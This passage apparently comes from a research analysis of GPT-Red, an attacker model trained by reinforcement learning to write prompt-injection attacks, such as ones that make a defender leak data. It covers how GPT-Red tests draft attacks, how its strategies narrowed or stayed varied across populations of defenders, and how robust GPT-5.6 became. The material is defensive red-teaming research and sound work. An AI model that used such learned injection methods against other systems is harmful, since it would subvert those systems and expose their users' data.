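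In each round, the training system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as making the defender leak data. GPT-Red can try draft attacks on the defender and read the results before it submits a final version. Automatic checks give an invalid attack a reward of zero. The system then inserts the final attack into the defender's task. It rewards GPT-Red if the attack achieved its goal and the defender if it resisted the attack and completed the task, and both models learn from these rewards.

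Wallace and colleagues call the dynamics "healthy and stable" based on smaller controlled runs in which one attacker and one defender learned together. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Cycling could produce a similar curve, so the researchers tested saved attackers against saved defenders from other points in training. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. If the players had been cycling as in matching pennies, some late attackers would have done worse than early ones against an old defender. This test is much better evidence against cycling than a smooth reward curve, although it covers only one kind of task.

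In preliminary experiments with one learning defender, the attackers often collapsed onto a small class of strategies. Attackers trained against a frozen defender were more likely to collapse, and did worse against defenders they had not trained on. This fits Tava's comparison, in which a learning defender only delayed the narrowing.

Adding more defenders seems to have helped. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen models, then tested the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses that only some of the models had. Since all nine models were frozen, this variety did not depend on the defenders' learning.

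Training against a population of defenders does not guarantee varied attacks, because expected reward is still linear in the attack probabilities. Suppose a general attack works 60% of the time against each of three defenders, and each defender also has a special attack that always works against it but fails against the other two. If the attacker cannot tell which defender it faces, the general attack gets an expected reward of 0.6 and each special attack only 0.33, so the best policy always uses the general one. If the attacker can test the defender first, it can get 1.0 by choosing the matching special attack. GPT-Red could test drafts, which probably made the population much more useful.

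Even then, the attacker needs only one attack for each defender. Nine specialised attacks would look varied as a collection, but a developer who deployed one of those defenders might see the same attack every time. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's attempts are diverse even within a single environment, but they base this on "qualitative inspection". They did not publish a count of distinct strategies, a measure of how variety changed during training, or figures for the collapse they describe with one defender. PIPETTE's developers, by contrast, measured how well their attacker's strategies explained a separate set of attacks.

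OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a prompt-injection exercise held out of training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6's robustness to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. These are large improvements, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The Go studies suggest a harder test, which is to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

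### Scale, starting point or population

GPT-Red combined enormous scale, a strong starting model and many defenders, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates their effects. Scale is the least likely explanation for the stability, because Wallace and colleagues' own controlled runs and Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters were already stable.

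The starting model probably mattered more. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, which could roughly match human attackers with a single attempt before any special training. A model like this succeeds often enough to provide a useful training signal for its first updates. Being able to test drafts should further raise the success rate of its final attack. AdvGRPO's results with a pretrained attacker also suggest that the starting model matters, though they come from a small number of seeds.

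The best candidates for explaining the variety of attacks are the population of defenders and the attacker's ability to find out which one it faces. A strong start does not explain it, because attackers trained against a single defender still narrowed to fewer kinds of attack. Scale may have mattered most for the strength of the attacks, since Wallace and colleagues saw more complex attacks emerge only later in training. Retraining GPT-Red at full scale, once with one defender and once with nine defenders but no chance to test drafts, would show how much the population and the testing each contributed to the variety.
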